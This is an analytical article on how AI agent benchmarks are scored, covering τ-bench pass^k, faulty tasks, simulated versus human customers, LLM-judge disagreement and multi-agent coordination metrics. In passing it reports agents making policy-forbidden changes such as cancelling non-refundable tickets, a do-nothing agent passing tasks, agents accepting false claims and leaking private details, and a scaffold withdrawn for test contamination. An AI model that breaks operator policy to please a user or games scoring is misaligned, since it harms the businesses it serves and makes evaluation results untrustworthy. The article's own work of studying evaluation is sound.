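For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, which for this agent would be almost 100% at *k* = 8. Pass@k suits programming tasks where failed attempts can be discarded, but in customer service a failed attempt may already have cancelled the wrong airline ticket.

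In practice, researchers run each task *n* times, count the *c* successes and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over tasks,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs has a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%, on that task.

Real agents usually do better than the independent formula predicts from their average. The README of the original repository, *τ-bench*, gives these results for GPT-4o on the airline tasks:

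| Attempts that must all succeed | Measured pass^k | 0.42ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 22.0% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 3.1% |

The two columns differ because some tasks are much easier than others. If task *i* has success rate *pᵢ*, pass^k is the average of *pᵢ*ᵏ, which is never lower than the *k*-th power of the average rate. An agent that averages 90% therefore has a pass^8 of at least 43%, which is its score if it succeeds 90% of the time on every task. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier for a company to use, because the company can send the tenth kind of request to a person.

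An agent can score well on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. HAL, an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, measures how often repeated runs of a task have the same result. On its page *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for consistency, higher than the 0.65 of an agent with 80.8% accuracy. Pass^k avoids this problem by counting only repeated success.

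### The agent that did nothing

In their audit of ten benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned an empty response to every request. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks that the empty agent passed, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is therefore identical to the initial one, and an agent that does nothing passes.

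The repository lists GPT-4o at 42%, slightly ahead of the agent that did nothing, so the exact ranking matters less than how high the do-nothing agent scored. Tasks that require no change do test something, because agents that try to be helpful often fail them by making the forbidden change. But these tasks can't distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket, applied the rule and explained the refusal from one that never replied. Reporting them separately from the tasks that require a change would at least make the problem visible.

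### Corrected tasks and higher scores

Many of the other tasks had wrong answers. HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set counts 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty, and its page for a cleaned set of 26 describes the faults. Some stored answers had the wrong passenger details, and some required cancellations that the policy forbids. Other tasks were ambiguous or asked for changes to flights on dates that had already passed.

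An agent that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would have scored 52% on the original set. The best agents on HAL's leaderboard for that set, *TAU-bench Airline*, scored 56%, and seven results lie between 50% and 56%. Agents that scored above 52% must have passed some faulty tasks, and they may have failed sound ones, so 52% was not a strict limit. Still, the faults probably hid much of the difference between the best models. HAL also withdrew the results of one scaffold because its worked examples contained tasks from the test.

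On the cleaned set, the best agent scores 83.1%. Some of the rise from 56% may come from newer models, since HAL has stopped adding models to the original leaderboard. The cleaned set is small, and one task changes the score by almost four points, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

GPT-4.1 allows a closer comparison because it was tested on both the original airline tasks and the versions that Barres and colleagues revised for τ²-bench. Its best score on HAL's original leaderboard is 36%, while Barres and colleagues report 56% on the revised tasks. The increase is consistent with the benchmark no longer marking correct work as wrong, but the two tests may also have differed in scaffold and simulated customer, so the corrections don't necessarily account for all 20 points.

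In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon examined which of an agent's mistakes matter most. Each additional mistake in an action that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. This is partly because tasks are scored by the final database, which also means that an error in the stored list of changes can reverse a task's result. The Amazon team also audited the tasks, and Sierra adopted many of its corrections, along with several from Anthropic, in τ³-bench, the 2026 version. Future AGI's *Tau bench explained* counts more than 75 corrected tasks.

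It is harder to tell how much these later corrections raised scores, because stronger models were released over the same period. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* in October 2026, with 80.2%. The *Veritas* audit showed in November 2026 that the τ²-bench tasks also contain errors.

τ³-bench also widens the coverage. In its banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, some of which describe tools that its instructions don't mention. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of these tasks. When Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, it solved 40%, so searching was only part of the difficulty.

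Another addition tests spoken conversations, in which an agent that mishears one letter of an email address may be unable to identify the customer. Voice agents solved 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and a poor connection. Text agents solved about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it.

### Mistakes by simulated customers

Even a correctly written task can give a wrong result if the simulated customer doesn't follow its instructions. Barres and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play both customer and agent, and two people reviewed each conversation for mistakes by the customer.

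| Domain | Conversations | Customer made a mistake | Mistake made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom (phone support) | 50 | 16% | 6% |

According to Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, typical problems were customers ending the conversation too early or leaving out a condition. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate of mistakes in telecom to the customer's tools. A customer who can check the simulated phone doesn't have to make up what the screen shows. The difference in total mistakes is large enough to trust, but the difference in mistakes that made the task impossible could easily be chance, since they occurred in only three telecom conversations and six retail ones.

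These mistakes limit how well any agent can do, especially on pass^k. If 13% of airline conversations became impossible at random, a perfect agent would pass 87% of single attempts, and its pass^8 would be 0.87⁸, or 33%. The mistakes probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower pass^8 less. Still, a low pass^8 may be due as much to the simulated customer's mistakes as to the agent's.

### Real people in the customer's place

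Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the agent and the scoring the same. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 original tasks. Each of three separate groups covered every task, so the researchers could measure how much people differ. They compared these conversations with ones in which 31 language models played the customer.

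The models were more cooperative and more uniform than people. They tended to give all their information at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people often objected. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task results and ratings of the agent. One group of people, compared with the others, scored 92.7.

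Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. Their evidence is stronger for the difference in behaviour than for a large error in the scores. To compare scores, they sorted the tasks into groups by difficulty and calculated

calibration error = Σ *w_b* |*s_b* − *h_b*|,

where *w_b* is the share of tasks in group *b*, and *s_b* and *h_b* are the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The error was 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer and 17.2 points for GPT-5.1. Between different groups of people it was 8.1 points. A well-chosen simulator can therefore come close to human success rates while behaving quite unlike a person.

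*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer tasks but a more varied group of people. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each candidate task five times with a simulated customer and picked three at each success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points, so the average success rate in simulation was 50%. The average with American participants was 45.2%.

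The gaps were larger when tasks were grouped by the agent's success rate with simulated customers. On tasks that the agent never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The first gap arises partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the 0% group probably included tasks that were difficult but not impossible for the agent. Chance in the sorting is less likely to explain the second gap, though each group had only three tasks.

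The study also found that the agent's success rate differed by dialect, which a test with a single simulated customer cannot show. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The dialect gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between participants from the four countries were not statistically significant.

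Changing the model that simulates the customer can affect scores as much as replacing it with people. Seshadri and colleagues, still using GPT-4o as the agent, found that it succeeded on 67.0% of all the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a wider range on the corrected retail tasks of τ³-bench. With the same standard design for the simulated customers, one agent succeeded 32.6% of the time when Gemma 3 27B played them and 56.0% when Qwen3-32B did. Many rival agents' scores differ by less than that, so scores are comparable only if the same model plays the customer.

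Making the simulator sound more human won't necessarily solve this. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several designs with 483 conversations between people and an agent. The designs that wrote most like people did not always best reproduce the agent's successes and failures. A simulator therefore needs a separate check against human results before anyone relies on its scores.

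### Different verdicts on the same conversation

A company that puts an agent to work has no stored database of correct outcomes, so it may use an LLM judge to grade the conversations. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, published in November, tested whether such a judge gives the same verdicts as the benchmark. Im ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents, and graded each one in several ways:

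- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database with the stored answer.
- An LLM judge read the conversation and the tool calls, in one version with the company's policy and in another without it.
- A simple trace check compared whether the agent had changed the database with whether the task called for a change.

Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the other verdicts. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly (task), whether it had followed the rules (policy), and whether it had changed the database when, and only when, it should have (commitment).

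A customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, like the 27-hour-old ticket described earlier. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark scores this as a failure because the reservation should still exist. The trace check also fails it and identifies the error as a change that the agent should not have made. The LLM judge passes it because the customer got what they asked for.

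Such disagreements were common. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

The human labels show which verdicts were closer to the truth. The judges in this table read the full conversations, and Im weighted the two agreement columns to represent all 2,160.

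| Grading method | Agrees with human task label | Agrees with human commitment label | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's end state | 81.8% | 75.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Trace check | 76.6% | 70.8% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 58.1% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 67.3% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 55.7% | 0 | 40 |

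A judge that passed every conversation would have matched the task labels 56.8% of the time, so GPT-4.1-mini's judgement added almost nothing. Giving it the policy didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, did better without the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

Some of those 40 verdicts may be more defensible than they look, because the human labellers judged compliance by how a conversation ended and did not count missteps that the agent had corrected. A judge given the policy may have penalised real breaches of procedure, such as acting before the customer had confirmed.

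The trace check did well for such a simple method, but it doesn't check what the agent changed. If a customer confirms an exchange and the agent exchanges the wrong item, the conversation passes because the task called for a change and a change occurred. Im's labelling guide marks such a case as a failure on task and commitment but a pass on policy. The trace check missed 29 of the 53 conversations that people marked as failures on commitment, and in 25 of those 29 the agent had made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. To use the check, a company would also have to specify in advance whether each request should lead to a change.

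The benchmark's scoring was the most accurate method but still disagreed with the human task label in about 18% of cases. It failed work that people considered correct (11.2% of conversations) more often than it passed work they considered wrong (7.0%). It also ignores how the agent reached the end state. An agent that cancels a 21-hour-old ticket without checking its age gets full marks, although it would also have cancelled a 27-hour-old one. Im cites another study of the airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database violated the policy even though the final database was correct.

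Im's exact percentages may not carry over to other settings, because both agents date from April 2025, all the judges came from OpenAI, and the labellers were Im and a coworker. The finding about forbidden changes rests on only 11 cases, but the difference between missing 10 or 11 of them and missing none is too large to be due to chance.

The policy labels are the least certain part of the study. The two labellers at first agreed on only 65% of conversations, and on 74% after they decided to judge compliance by the final state. No automatic method matched the final policy labels better than marking every conversation as compliant, which would have matched 68.8% of them. Until people agree more often on what counts as following the policy, it will be hard to tell whether a program or a judge has graded compliance correctly.

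## MultiAgentBench and the scoring of coordination

The phone tasks in τ²-bench require an agent and a customer to coordinate, but the score depends only on whether the phone works at the end. MultiAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark for teams of language-model agents, also scores how well the team worked together. Such a score could help explain why a team failed, which the final result can't. But the benchmark's milestone score mainly rewards teams for spreading credit widely, and its ratings of communication and planning have little connection with success at the task. AgentWorld and AgentCollabBench, both from 2026, replace general ratings with narrower questions that are easier to check, though each misses part of coordination.

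### Six scenarios and four team structures

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, placed teams in four scenarios with a shared goal and two with conflicting goals.

| Scenario | What the agents do | What the task score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research | write a proposal that answers five set questions | an LLM judge's ratings of innovation, safety and feasibility |
| Minecraft | build a structure from a description of every block | blocks of the right type in the right place and orientation |
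| Database | find out why a database is slow | cases in which one of the team's two guesses is right |
| Coding | write a piece of software | whether it runs, follows the instructions and is well written |
| Bargaining | negotiate over a product, with two buyers and two sellers | an LLM judge's ratings of strategy, progress and interaction |
| Werewolf | find the werewolves hidden among the villagers | daily goals met and games won by the villagers |

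MultiAgentBench gives its agents different roles. In the research scenario, each agent's profile comes from the past work of a real author. In the database scenario, each of five agents investigates one possible cause of a problem. In the bargaining scenario, buyers and sellers have personalities and negotiating styles. The judge rates how they negotiate, not how much money they make, which a test with rival businesses would measure.

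The task scores vary in quality. In the database task, a team that named two of the five possible causes at random would be right 40% of the time. The five models tested scored between 28.5% and 53%, so it is doubtful whether some of them diagnosed anything.

MultiAgentBench can connect a team of agents in four ways. In a star, one planner gives tasks to all the other agents and collects their reports. A tree adds a layer of planners between the top planner and the agents who do the work. In a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next. In a graph, agents communicate directly with one another. The main comparison of models used the graph. Zhu, Du and colleagues compared all four structures only in the research scenario, where the star and the graph earned similar task scores and the tree did worst.

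One game of Werewolf, in which GPT-4o played both sides, shows why a separate score for coordination would be useful. The seer, a villager who can check one player's identity each night, found a werewolf on the first night but told nobody for fear of becoming a target. When the werewolves attacked the seer, the witch had an antidote but kept it for later. The villagers lost, and the result alone doesn't show that they had the information and the means to do better but failed to share them.

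### The milestone score

For each task, a language model watches for milestones, such as a complete first draft of a research proposal, and records which agents contributed to each one. If a team has *N* agents and *M* milestones, and agent *j* contributed to *nⱼ* of them, then

KPI = (1 / *NM*) Σ *nⱼ*.

KPI stands for "key performance indicator". With five agents and four milestones, the denominator is 20:

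| What the team did | Sum of *nⱼ* | KPI |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reached all four milestones alone | 4 | 0.20 |
| Four agents reached one milestone each | 4 | 0.20 |
| All five agents contributed to two milestones, and the team never reached the others | 10 | 0.50 |
| All five agents contributed to all four milestones | 20 | 1.00 |

The KPI equals the share of milestones reached, multiplied by the average share of the team that gets credit for each. A team that stops halfway can therefore score more than twice as much as a team that finishes. One agent working alone scores only 0.20, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure participation. But a team that divides the work neatly among four specialists also scores 0.20, even though dividing work is one of the main reasons to use a team.

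The formula also makes large teams look worse. In the research scenario, the model that assigns credit can name only the top two or three contributors to a milestone. A team of three can reach a KPI of 1, but a team of five can't exceed 0.60 and a team of seven can't exceed 0.43. When Zhu, Du and colleagues increased research teams from one agent to seven, the KPI fell, which they attribute to the growing complexity of collaboration. The limit on credit would have lowered the larger teams' scores even if they had worked together perfectly. The task score rose gradually over the same range, so the falling KPI is poor evidence that the extra agents made the teams perform worse.

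### The judge's scores for communication and planning

An LLM judge gives each team two further scores from 1 to 5, one for communication and one for planning. The communication score depends on whether messages were clear, suited the agents' roles and relationships, and helped with the task. A team that never communicates gets 0. The planning score depends on whether the team assigned tasks clearly, defined roles, divided the work sensibly and made progress. The coordination score is the average of the two, multiplied by 20 to put it on a 100-point scale.

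To check the judge, six people familiar with language research rated 60 Werewolf tasks, with two people rating each one. The appendix gives the averages for each model:

| Model | Communication (people) | Communication (judge) | Planning (people) | Planning (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.61 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
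| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.19 | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.00 |

The judge and the human raters agree on which two models did best but disagree about GPT-4o mini, which the humans rated well above Llama 3.1 70B for communication and the judge rated slightly below it. Zhu, Du and colleagues put the largest gap between the judge's and the humans' communication scores at 0.38, but for GPT-4o mini it is 0.61. They also say that they calculated correlations between the two sets of scores, but the appendix reports only the averages. Averages can match even if the judge and the humans disagree about most individual games, so the table is weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

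The check also covered only Werewolf, a game played mostly by talking, so it gives little evidence about whether the judge can grade a team that is supposed to build something.

### A high coordination score for a team that built almost nothing

The Minecraft results make that question hard to avoid:

| Model | Task score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.60 | 61.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.15 | 69.00 |
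| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.12 | 54.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.05 | 63.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.21 | 75.00 |

Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score but got about 0.2% of the blocks right. Zhu, Du and colleagues conclude that good coordination can't make up for a weak ability to carry out the task. They trace the failure to the model's tool calls. Fewer than half of them could run, compared with around 80% for the other two Llama models and almost 100% for the GPT models. Placing a block can require three calls, to fetch it, walk to the site and put it down. If each call works less than half the time and the failures are independent, all three succeed in fewer than one attempt in eight.

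The broken tool calls explain the task score but not the coordination score. Perhaps the agents planned sensibly and wrote clear messages, and failed only at using tools. In that case, 75 could be a fair mark for their discussion, and the two scores would measure separate abilities.

However, the published instructions for scoring communication give the judge the task results and tell it to consider whether the messages helped the team make progress. An average of 3.75 out of 5 for a team that built almost nothing suggests that the judge gave more weight to how the messages read than to what they achieved. A well-coordinated team would also have noticed that its blocks weren't appearing and changed its plan.

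The appendix gives an example of bad communication that still sounds cooperative. Two Minecraft agents keep telling each other, in almost the same words, to get sandstone from a chest. Another pair keeps agreeing to design extra blocks. Then all communication stops for the remaining 15 rounds. Every message is clear, polite and friendly, so a judge that paid little attention to results could give the conversation a good mark.

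One model in one scenario isn't conclusive, but the coding results point in the same direction. Ranking the five models by coding score gives the exact reverse of ranking them by coordination score. GPT-4o mini had the highest coding score (65.1) and the lowest coordination score (66.3), while GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest coding score (55.5) and the highest coordination score (76.2). This doesn't prove that the judge is wrong, since a stronger model may need less discussion to write a good program.

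In the MultiAgentBench paper's table, the same model has the highest coordination score and the highest task score in only two of the six scenarios, bargaining and Werewolf. With five models, chance alone would produce about one such match. Zhu, Du and colleagues nevertheless call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score, citing three matches.

A direct test would be to give the judge the same messages with altered task results. If its score barely changed, it would be grading the messages alone. An independent rerun would also help. MASEval's documentation page *MultiAgentBench* describes a new implementation based on a bug-fixed copy of the original code, but it lists Minecraft as untested and says nobody has yet validated the new implementation's results against the original. All five models in the original study date from 2024, so their scores are no guide to current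 agents.

### The share of actions that helped

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check whether a team succeeded, instead of asking a judge how good the teamwork was. The benchmark has 100 tasks written by people, and 100 variants written by a language model, in an online role-playing game. Teams of 3 to 20 agents have 25 to 55 rounds to make objects, defeat monsters or trade. Each agent makes one tool call per round and learns the others' plans only through chat. A single call covers a whole activity, such as walking to a tree and cutting it down, so clumsy control is less likely to ruin a good plan than in Minecraft.

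Causal collaboration effectiveness (CCE) is the share of all the team's actions that contributed to success. If *T* is the set of all actions, including chat messages, and *C* is the set of actions that contributed, then

CCE = |*C*| / |*T*|.

To find *C*, an LLM judge first identifies the action that achieved the goal. It then works backwards one round at a time, adding any action that it judges helped enable an action already in *C*.

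In one example, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. The staff needs five sticks and a bead. The wizard already has the bead, and each log makes four sticks. The judge traces back from the making of the staff to the sticks, and then to the logs that the lumberjack handed over in rounds 2 and 4. Of the team's 27 actions, 12 contributed to the staff, so the CCE is 12/27, or 44.4%.

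The four main models had these results on the original 100 tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed | CCE, all tasks | CCE, completed tasks | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | about 0.625 | 7.5 |

The paper doesn't state DeepSeek's average CCE for completed tasks, but we can calculate it by dividing the average CCE for all tasks by the success rate, because failed tasks always count as zero.

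Each failed task scores zero whatever its agents did. Shu and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that less than a third of all actions contributed to success even for the best model, and that DeepSeek wasted nearly 88% of its actions. Most of that supposed waste comes from the 80 tasks DeepSeek failed. When teams succeeded, between 57% and 65% of their actions helped. On that measure the models are close, and DeepSeek is ahead of Gemini. The overall CCE therefore adds little to the success rate, and the figure for completed tasks is more informative.

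The judge's decisions are fairly consistent. A person who labelled 84 actions agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1, on 69 of them (82%). Claude Sonnet 4's decisions matched GPT-4.1's in 84% of 7,298 cases, and three different judges ranked the four models in the same order. This evidence is more convincing than the Werewolf averages because it compares individual decisions, though only one person did the labelling.

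The word "causal" is too strong for this method. The judge is told to include any action that was "even somewhat helpful", and nobody reran a game without an action to see whether the team would still have succeeded. CCE measures how many actions plausibly helped, so Shu and colleagues describe it as an upper limit on the share of useful actions.

### Idle teammates, unlucky scouts and near misses

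CCE handles a team that relies on one agent better than a plain success rate does. Suppose three agents take nine actions each, and all of one agent's actions are useful but none of the others' are. The CCE is 9/27, or 0.33, even though the task succeeded. But a team in which each agent takes three useful actions and wastes six also scores 0.33. To separate the two cases, Shu and colleagues define a contribution score for each agent, the share of its own actions that helped. The scores would be 100%, 0% and 0% for the first team and 33% each for the second.

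CCE also depends on team size. If one agent did all the work, the score would be about 0.05 in a team of 20 but 0.33 in a team of three, so an average over teams of different sizes is hard to interpret.

Useful work that finds nothing is harder to score, because CCE scores actions by how things turned out and can penalise a good decision that was unlucky. Suppose three scouts each search a different valley for iron, and only one finds any. Searching all three valleys was sensible because nobody knew where the iron was. If the other scouts report that their valleys are empty and this helps the team decide where to go, the judge may count their searches. If the iron turns up before they report, their searches probably count as waste.

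The biggest weakness of the CCE is that it gives every failed task a zero, however well the agents coordinated. If the lumberjack and the woodworker deliver everything on time but the round limit arrives one action before the wizard can make the staff, the team gets the same zero as one whose members ignored one another. AgentWorld's partial success rate, the share of checkpoints reached, gives some credit for a near miss, but it doesn't directly measure coordination. Gemini reached 71.5% of checkpoints on average while completing 52% of tasks.

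The zero rule also guarantees that CCE and success rise together, so a correlation between them can't show that better coordination leads to more success. MultiAgentBench's judge has the opposite problem, since it can give a team high marks regardless of the outcome. Tracing back from the checkpoints a failed team reached would be a reasonable compromise.

AgentWorld's better evidence about coordination comes from an experiment that doesn't need CCE. Shu and colleagues changed how Gemini 3 Flash's agents could communicate and counted completed tasks:

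| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No chat, but a shared plan written by people | 17.6% |
| No chat | 22.9% |
| Normal chat | 52.0% |
| One agent sees all messages and directs the team | 60.0% |

Removing chat more than halved the success rate, which is strong evidence that the agents' messages helped. A single agent with every role and item completed 28.6% of tasks, so some tasks didn't need a team. The shared plan didn't help, and Shu and colleagues suggest that agents who couldn't talk had no way to repair it when something went wrong. The percentages for the altered teams are consistent with a sample of about 35 tasks, so the gap between 22.9% and 17.6% is about two tasks and could easily be chance.

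GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini but completed fewer tasks. In a sample of 61 faulty messages from Gemini's agents, 23 were out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. CCE should count such messages as wasted actions, while a judge that scores communication as a whole might rate the team as helpful.

### Constraints and false beliefs passed between agents

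A team can lose an important instruction without the loss showing in its success rate or CCE. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three agents prepare to deploy software. A configuration manager passes on the name of a verified container image, the package from which the software must run. A security auditor names a different image. The deployment engineer then produces a complete and valid configuration file that uses the wrong one. The file passes every check on the outcome, even though the team has lost the requirement to use the verified image.

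Their benchmark has 900 tasks in software development, software operations and data engineering, mostly drafted by a language model and then reviewed by two people. Each task plants something specific in a team of two to six agents and follows what happens to it:

- A constraint tests whether an agent keeps to a rule when its teammates urge it to make an exception.
- A marked piece of information, or tracer, tests how far an exact name or code travels through the team.
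- A false statement tests how many of the other agents' responses treat it as true.
- A private detail from one task tests whether it turns up in the next.

The tracer score is the deepest layer the tracer reaches divided by the team's deepest layer. In a chain of four agents, numbered from layer 0 to layer 3, a tracer code that appears in the third agent's message but not the fourth's scores 2/3. A program looks for an exact match, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but an agent that correctly paraphrased the information would get no credit.

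| Model | Constraint broken | Tracer score | False statement accepted | Private details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.9% | 94.0% | 20.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.5% | 84.5% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 3.4% | 80.3% | 17.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 62.6% | 40.3% | 4.9% |

Mazumder and colleagues' significance tests don't support their conclusion that no model is best at everything. They base that conclusion on GPT 4.1 mini leading on false statements and leaks, and Qwen leading on the other two measures. But the differences in leaks could all be due to chance, and so could the differences in false statements among the three stronger models. Qwen was significantly better than every other model on tracers and not significantly worse than any of them on any measure.

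The more useful finding is that scores varied with how the agents were connected. For GPT 4.1 mini, the average tracer score was at least 96% when agents could communicate directly, 78% in branching trees and only 50% where several branches merged into one. In three of the four models, an agent in a merging structure was at least twice as likely to drop a tracer as an agent in a chain. When an agent combines several reports, a requirement that appears in only one of them is easily lost. Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for a particular structure instead of running the same task in all of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. But the container image example shows how the loss happens, and it suggests testing whether fewer requirements are lost when the merging agent has to list every constraint it received before it writes anything.

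The score for false statements is harder to interpret as a measure of bad teamwork. An agent that can't check a teammate's claim may be right to rely on it, since a team whose members questioned everything would get little done. The measure did respond as expected in a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, where more plausible falsehoods spread further.

LLM judges decide whether agents broke constraints or accepted false statements. One of the human annotators agreed with GPT 4.1 mini's verdicts on 86.7% of 270 items and with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's on 82.2%. But the published results come from a third judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for which the paper reports no comparison with human annotators. A program calculates the tracer and leak scores, so they don't depend on an LLM judge.

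Mazumder and colleagues have not yet tested whether teams with better scores complete more tasks. For some constraints, task completion would be the wrong standard, because a team that deploys an unverified image has broken a security requirement even if the software runs perfectly.

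## MAC-Bench and the question whether tasks need several agents

A team of agents can complete more tasks than a single agent without coordinating, because several agents usually do more computing than one. Suppose an agent solves a programming task 30% of the time. If five copies attempt it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If a test can pick out the correct program, the team achieves that success rate without its members exchanging any messages. For this reason, Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that benchmarks that report only task success "reward compute, not coordination".

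MAC-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of office and software work, addresses the problem by using tasks whose parts depend on one another and giving single agents and teams the same token limits. Under those limits, a single agent made more progress than three of the four multi-agent systems tested. This is good evidence against assuming that more agents are better. But the tasks don't require more than one agent, so the scores measure something broader than collaboration.

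### One office task in three versions

Suppose an office has to arrange a training day. In the serial version, an agent finds a date when the trainer is free, books a room for that date and sends an invitation that names the room. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a second agent would spend most of its time waiting.

Now suppose that three offices each hold a training day with its own trainer, room and budget. Arranging the three days makes up independent branches of the task, so three agents can work at the same time and finish sooner, but they have nothing to coordinate.

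The branches become interdependent if the three offices share one trainer and one set of laptops, and a printed programme has to list all the dates. Organising each office's training day is still a substantial job, but if one office changes its date, it may take the trainer away from another and make the programme wrong. Three agents that don't communicate could each make a reasonable plan that conflicts with the others.

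Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-Bench*, count something as a branch only if it leads to a result that can be checked separately and an agent can make progress on it before exchanging results with others. Looking up the trainer's phone number wouldn't count. Branches are interdependent if one needs another's output, their parts have to fit together, or they affect a shared resource. Three agents reading the same training policy wouldn't be enough to make their branches interdependent.

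The researchers applied these definitions to 50 randomly chosen tasks from each of three benchmarks that developers often use to test agent teams: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GAIA, whose questions require searching and other tools.

| Benchmark | Single or mainly serial work | Independent branches | Interdependent branches | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 49 (98%) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
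| SWE-bench Verified | 49 (98%) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 (74%) | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Two language models sorted the tasks. DeepSeek-Flash proposed a label for each one, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the evidence and changed 52 of the 150 labels. With that many changes, another model might well have changed some labels again. The paper reports no human check and no measure of agreement. The models also saw only excerpts of long repositories and attachments, so they could have missed dependencies elsewhere in the code.

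The figure for SWE-bench Verified is still plausible, because each of its tasks is a single repair. The estimate that 22% of Terminal-Bench tasks have interdependent branches is much less certain. If the labels are roughly right, a team's higher score on GAIA or SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of how well its agents divide and reconcile work. A second agent could still help with a serial task, for example by checking the first one's answer.

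### How MAC-Bench builds and checks its tasks

To get more interdependent tasks, Chen and colleagues started from 100 tasks in six existing collections of professional and software work. They broke each task into subtasks and recorded which ones needed another's output or changed the same resource. A program collected patterns of two or three connected subtasks that occurred in at least two tasks, then combined them into larger plans. The researchers turned such plans into concrete tasks with real applications or software projects.

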